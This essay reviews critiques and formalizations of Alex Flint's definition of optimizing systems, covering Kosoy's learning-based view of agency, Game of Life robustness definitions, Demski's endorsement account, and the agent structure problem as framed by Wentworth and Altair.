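Kosoy's main objection is that the definition misses an essential property of AI. She puts it as "agency = optimization + learning". An agent, in her sense, can steer any of a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She finds this idea throughout the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and in a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They score an agent π by its performance in every computable environment μ:

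intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so simple environments count for more. An agent that does well in one complicated environment and badly everywhere else gets a low score.

A corridor with food at one end illustrates Kosoy's point. If the food is on the right, a robot that always walks right will reach it from any starting point, even if it is shoved along the way. By Flint's definition, the robot and corridor together are an optimizing system, just as they would be if the robot searched for food and remembered where it found it. The two robots' results differ only when someone moves the food to the left, because the first robot will keep walking right.

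Flint's terms can capture part of this difference. If the configuration includes the food's position, moving the food is a perturbation, and only the searching robot has a basin that includes both positions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested a related measure of generality in the comments in 2020. But a system can have a wide basin without learning anything, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees in many kinds of weather. A basin also cannot cover universes with different physical laws, because these are not configurations of a single system and no perturbation leads from one to another.

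Flint never claimed to have defined agency, as he had conceded to Ngo. Kosoy acknowledges that Flint separates goal-directed agents from optimizing systems but complains that he does not explain how they differ. This is mostly fair, since Flint only hints at an answer when he discusses retargetability. Like Ngo, Kosoy also prefers utility functions to target sets, but she considers the use of target sets a less central problem.

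The lack of learning matters more for Flint's claim that optimizing systems deserve special attention because they could reshape the world. Kosoy argues that people need to distinguish AI risk from other risks to think constructively about solutions. A category of "optimization risks" would include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming. It would also include false vacuum collapse, in which an accident at a particle accelerator creates a bubble of lower-energy space that expands and destroys whatever it reaches. These dangers need very different solutions.

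Flint might not object to a category as broad as Kosoy's "optimization risks", because his own description of existential catastrophe covers disasters of every kind. But Kosoy is still right that a category that also includes vacuum bubbles helps little in preventing an AI disaster.

Learning does not clearly separate these cases either. Requiring it excludes the vacuum bubble, which expands in the same way whatever it meets. Pandemics are harder to exclude, because a population of bacteria can evolve resistance to many different drugs, including ones its ancestors never encountered. If that counts as learning, bacteria satisfy at least part of Kosoy's description of an agent; otherwise, she needs a more precise account of learning than the review gives.

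### Embedded agents and AI services

Kosoy thinks that work on the problems in *Embedded Agency* should start from the agent, not the optimizing system, because learning is essential to those problems. She says the entire difficulty is arguably to define learning without an unphysical division between the agent and the world. She had recently worked on this herself and did not think the concept of an optimizing system helped much.

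Kosoy's criterion is hard to apply without that division. To ask whether an agent would succeed in another universe, one has to say which part of this universe is the agent and imagine the same agent elsewhere. Flint's definition does not require identifying an agent, so it cannot be used to ask that question.

But her claim about "the entire difficulty" goes too far. An agent that already knew everything about its universe, including its own program, would have nothing left to learn but could still get confused about actions it will not take.

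Kosoy also doubts that optimizing systems form a class between Drexler's AI services and goal-directed agents. She asks for an example that is an AI system, unlike Flint's tree. Wentworth had suggested in 2020 that even the tree might be an agent, since it grows roots towards water and drops its leaves as the seasons change.

A better example would have been the training of Flint's face-recognizing network by gradient descent. Such training is usually an optimizing system, because if someone changes some of the network's weights halfway through, further training tends to bring the errors back down. Few people would call this process an agent. The class that Kosoy questions is therefore not empty, although Flint is wrong to count all optimizing systems as AI services. As the reader from Johns Hopkins noted, that would make a thermostat an AI system, and perhaps the square-root program too.

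The example supports less strongly Flint's claim that this class deserves special attention. Kosoy agrees that many dangerous systems are not deliberately built as agents. Her explanation is that agency can arise unintentionally and is hard to avoid in a system powerful enough for a "pivotal act", an action that decisively changes the world's prospects. This fits the training example better than Flint's explanation does, because the main reason to worry about a training run is what it might produce. But she gives no argument in the review that such power tends to bring agency, and whether it does depends on how powerful systems work internally.

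## Use in research on the structure of agents

Flint's definition describes how a system behaves, not how it is built. Two readers discussed this limit in the comments in June 2020. One of them, Rohin Shah, used Flint's terms to define a task, what it means to solve one, and how general a system is. He then rebuilt an argument for AI risk from these definitions, but found that they could not express intent alignment, the idea that an AI is trying to do what its operators want. In Flint's example of a ball in a valley, the target set describes where the ball ends up. If a clumsy robot tries to carry the ball to the bottom but keeps dropping it, there is no target set at the bottom, even though the robot intends exactly what its owner wants.

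John Wentworth connected Flint's tree to Scott Garrabrant's 2019 question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If it does, a tree that finds water and prepares for winter should contain something that works like a model of its surroundings. Duality could not answer this question, because of Wentworth's counterexample of the AI that survives the loss of a server. Flint returned to the theme in April 2021 in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, which warns against picturing intelligent systems as agents separate from an environment. Answering Garrabrant's question first required a more exact version of Flint's definition of optimization.

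### Gliders and eaters

Ramana Kumar and the forum user Vika published *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* in October 2021. John Conway's Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The rules are deterministic and do not distinguish an agent from its environment.

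Vika and Kumar call any state of the grid a pattern. To ask how one thing would fare in different surroundings, they use a pattern p for the thing, a pattern c (the context) for the surroundings, and a mask m that marks the cells where p overwrites c. The combined starting state is

c(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise

By default, the mask covers the live cells of p and a border one cell wide around them.

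Let P be a set of grid states and C a set of contexts. The pattern p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) reaches some state in P. P is Flint's target set. C supplies both the variety of starting points and the perturbations, since a context can contain something that will crash into p a thousand steps later. The basin of attraction is the largest C within which p is robust for P. The larger C is and the smaller P is, the more the pattern resembles an optimizing system.

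Vika and Kumar's counterpart to the ball in the valley is the eater, a small pattern that can destroy a glider and then repair itself. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Let p be the eater, let C be the boards on which gliders are heading for it, and let P contain a single state, the eater alone on the board. C is infinite because a glider can start at any distance, yet every run ends in that single state. The basin is otherwise narrow. Vika and Kumar first made this claim for every kind of travelling pattern, but limited it to gliders after a reader objected. The reader also thought that a glider would have to arrive along one particular diagonal.

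They treat the block, a two-by-two square of live cells, as the counterpart of the bottle cap, and count neither as an optimizing system. Each cell in the block has three live neighbours, so the block does not change. Deleting one cell leaves a gap with exactly three live neighbours, which fills at the next step, while the other three cells have two neighbours each and survive. Adding a live cell against one side instead gives the two nearest cells of the block four neighbours, so they die, and after four steps no live cells remain on the board. By Flint's wording, the block is therefore a weak optimizing system for its own shape, as the cap is. The formal definition does not directly capture the recovery from a deleted cell, because a context cannot alter the cells of p at the start.

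That limitation comes from the mask, which separates the pattern from its surroundings, a division Flint wanted to avoid. Vika and Kumar use the mask only to set up the first state, and after that the grid evolves as one undivided system. The mask also lets them ask what the same pattern would do in other surroundings, as Kosoy's account of agency requires.

They also distinguish two conditions that Flint's phrase "evolve towards" conflates. A run *achieves* P if it is in P at some step, and *fixes* P if it stays there from some step onwards. A run in which a glider crosses a cell achieves "this cell is alive" but does not fix it. The definition of robustness uses the weaker condition, achieving P.

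Even when stated exactly, the definition admits too much. If P is the set of all boards that combine p with some context, every pattern achieves P at step zero. Vika and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, since one or two stray cells on it soon die out. They dropped the example because they realized that every finite pattern is surrounded by empty space, where stray cells can die out just as well. Excluding such cases requires a measure of the size of P and C. They leave the choice open, mentioning the number of states, the number of live cells, the area and the complexity as candidates. Counting states works poorly on an infinite grid, because removing half of a basin's states can leave the count unchanged. For example, there are as many boards with a glider at an even distance from the eater as there are with a glider at any distance.

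They define retargetability relative to a set of possible goals. A pattern is retargetable if, for each goal in the set, a small change turns it into a pattern that is robust for that goal, with the same contexts used for every goal. One example is a glider gun, which emits a stream of gliders and can be rotated to fire into any quarter of the board. The rotation is small when measured by the length of its description, but it changes a great many cells. The other example is a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, built out of Life cells. Writing a new input on its tape changes its output, and the change to the tape is small by every measure they consider.

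A pocket calculator is retargetable in the same sense as the Turing machine, and neither is much like an agent, which weakens Flint's suggestion that retargetability might lead to a concept of agency. Vika and Kumar also suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness, because if a small change to the tape gives the machine a new goal, any context that makes that change will make it stop pursuing the old one. The conflict seems real but limited, since it arises only in contexts that can reach the tape, and one could build a wall around the tape.

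One of their open questions is whether, for some sets of contexts, a pattern has to do something like perception to be robust. This is a version of Garrabrant's question. A reader who knew the game well replied that most Life patterns fall apart when anything changes, and that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any one of its cells. The same reader sketched a pattern that might survive any single incoming glider. Its outer wall would collapse predictably when hit, triggering machinery inside to rebuild it. Such a pattern would detect and repair damage, which is perhaps a crude form of perception, but it would have no model of the board and would not search over plans. If it can be built, a pattern can have some robustness without an agent's structure.

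### The friend on the way to the airport

Abram Demski approached the subject through Yudkowsky's measure, which is based on how likely an outcome at least as good would have been without optimization. In *Meaning & Agency* (2023), Demski discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport. The measure compares the friend with a driver who turns at random. If the route has ten junctions with two exits each, and only one sequence of turns gets there in time, the friend scores 10 bits.

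But nobody who knows the friend expects them to drive at random. An observer may have no idea which way the friend will turn at any junction and still be 95 per cent sure that they will arrive on time. At that probability, the score is −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits. To recover the 10 bits, the observer has to forget that a competent driver is in the car while keeping every other belief about cars and roads. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would need an "agency detector" to find what must be forgotten, so the measure can be used to check a guess about where an agent is, but not to find one.

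A commenter replied that Flint's framework avoids the problem because one can compare how well the actual path does with the average across every path the whole system might follow. That average includes the friend's own path, but countless others outweigh it. Demski answered that he could find no such comparison in Flint, who looks for basins in the dynamics of the entire system. The commenter agreed that it was not meant as a summary of Flint, whose ideas had merged with the commenter's own. Both still held that Flint's framework removes the need to imagine the agent deleted.

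Flint's test can be applied without first knowing where the agent is. For a friend driving to the airport, Flint would treat the friend, the car and the roads as one system, close a street or move the car to another district, and see whether the car still ends up at the airport. He still needs a baseline for judging size, because a target set is small only relative to some way of weighing configurations. The commenter conceded that the same is true of paths. Gleave had shown that this weighing can be arbitrary, but it doesn't require locating the agent first either.

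Demski proposes endorsement as a replacement. Roughly, an observer sees someone as optimizing for a goal if the observer, given the same goal, would make the same choice after learning what that person chose. For example, a passenger who wants to reach the airport endorses the driver if the passenger would take whatever turn the driver takes. Demski notes that this resembles *The ground of optimization* when the "choice" is the state of a whole system at one moment. The observer then endorses the system if, without knowing which states score well, they would accept its state as a plausible answer.

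He gives several reasons for preferring this to Flint's approach, including that Flint's approach requires dynamics that stay the same over time, which suits a goal like "be president" better than "become president in 2030". This is easy to fix, at least in part, by including the date in the configuration. The target set can then be all the states in 2030 in which the person holds office, and a system can reach that set without staying in it.

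Demski is also suspicious of a definition that depends on perturbations nobody may ever see. On this point, Flint's position is stronger for any inquiry into structure, because the main evidence that the robot in the valley differs from gravity is its ability to get past barriers, even if nobody ever builds a barrier.

Endorsement has a problem that Flint's definition avoids. One reader asked whether Alice, if she plays chess better than Bob, would fail to recognize him as an agent because she would not adopt his moves. A similar worry came up about children, and Demski suggested judging children from the standpoint of an observer with less time, memory or data. Flint's definition needs no such adjustment, because a weak player who still beats weaker opponents after losing a piece is part of an optimizing system regardless of how well the observer plays.

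Finally, the commenter argued that the two accounts have different subjects. In this view, optimization is the broader phenomenon and includes the erosion of mountains, while agents are the optimizers that have beliefs and intentions. Dovetail also starts with optimization and moves to agents. Its article *Defining agents* argues that successful agents are optimizers, so detecting optimization is one way to begin detecting agents.

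### From behaviour to structure

Wentworth sharpened Garrabrant's question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The post opens with the theorem Wentworth was after, as stated by Thomas Kwa, who had offered a prize for progress. The premise is that a system steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small region of their possible states. The desired conclusion is that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, for example, its optimization power grows. The premise is close to Flint's definition, with a small target set and an added requirement that the target be far away.

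One commenter offered two naive counterexamples but doubted that either refuted the claim. A nuclear bomb very reliably drives distant objects into disorder, but disorder is not a small region. A pathogen released into a large population steers people towards coughing without having a model or a plan. The commenter added that perhaps something with goals must have built the pathogen, but this is a weak defence because natural diseases also make people cough. A better defence would add Flint's robustness requirement to the premise and ask how many different obstacles the pathogen can overcome. Flint also commented, claiming that he could test the conclusion by taking an agent whose modelling and planning are both some kind of gradient descent and building another agent from it.

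Dovetail's version is Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), which came out of a project with six collaborators at AI Safety Camp. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values used to choose among those results. He uses "policy" for anything that may or may not have this structure.

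A policy and an environment take turns. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and acts, and the environment changes in response. If s is the state of the environment and m the memory of the policy, then

next s = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s))))

where the two Φ functions update each side, obs extracts what the policy can see, and act extracts what it does.

A theorem would need a class of environments, a class of policies, a measure of how well each policy performs across all the environments by time t, and a score between 0 and 1 for agent structure. The environments must be varied. If they were all mazes without loops and the goal were to reach the end, a policy that always keeps to the left wall would succeed every time, though nobody would call it an agent.

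One then discards the policies that perform badly and looks at what the rest have in common. Some of these may be look-up tables, which list an action for every possible history of observations and have no structure of interest. Altair removes them by limiting the length of a policy's description. With one binary observation per step, a full table needs about 2.1 million rows for 20 steps and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Another way is to enlarge the class of environments until it includes a history that the table doesn't list. This is closer to Flint's approach because it relies on robustness.

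The hoped-for theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, its running time and its shortfall from ideal performance. Ideally, for any fixed limit on length, this minimum would approach 1 as the running time grows and the shortfall shrinks to zero. Altair stresses that this is not yet a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined.

If policies are strings of bits, the limit as stated requires every policy of length n or less whose shortfall vanishes to have a structure score of exactly 1. There are at most 2^(n+1) − 1 policies of that length, so they have only finitely many structure scores, and the minimum cannot approach 1 without reaching it. A single short rule that does ideally well in the long run without being a perfect agent, as the wall-follower does in its mazes, would therefore refute the statement. For the statement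 to hold, the class of environments would have to prevent every such rule from doing ideally well.

This makes the weaker theorems that Altair lists seem more promising. One is that policies that do better than average have some agent structure. Another is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their particular environment. He also allows that agent structure might be formally undecidable, in which case no general procedure could determine whether a policy has it.

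This formalism draws partly on Flint. It still defines agent-like behaviour as a system's path heading for a specific target under a wide range of conditions. But it replaces the basin with a class of environments and the target set with a performance score, much as Kosoy and Ngo had wanted. It also restores the division between policy and environment. Altair defends this division as a simplification without which progress would be much harder, and leaves embedded agents to later work. As a result, a theorem of this kind would not apply to Flint's tree until someone had decided which part of the tree is the policy, and Flint argued that this question may have no answer.

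Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture" and considers what would follow either way. If it is mostly true, observing a system from outside could put a bound on how agent-like it is, perhaps using the performance scores that developers already record in training. If it is false, some systems can perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail concludes that these would be less dangerous. That conclusion is too hasty, because a system that drives the world towards a harmful target from almost any starting point, and resists attempts to divert it, is dangerous whatever is inside it. It might be reasonable to expect, though, that a system without a world model or a planner will not invent new ways to reach its target once conditions differ from those in which it has succeeded before.
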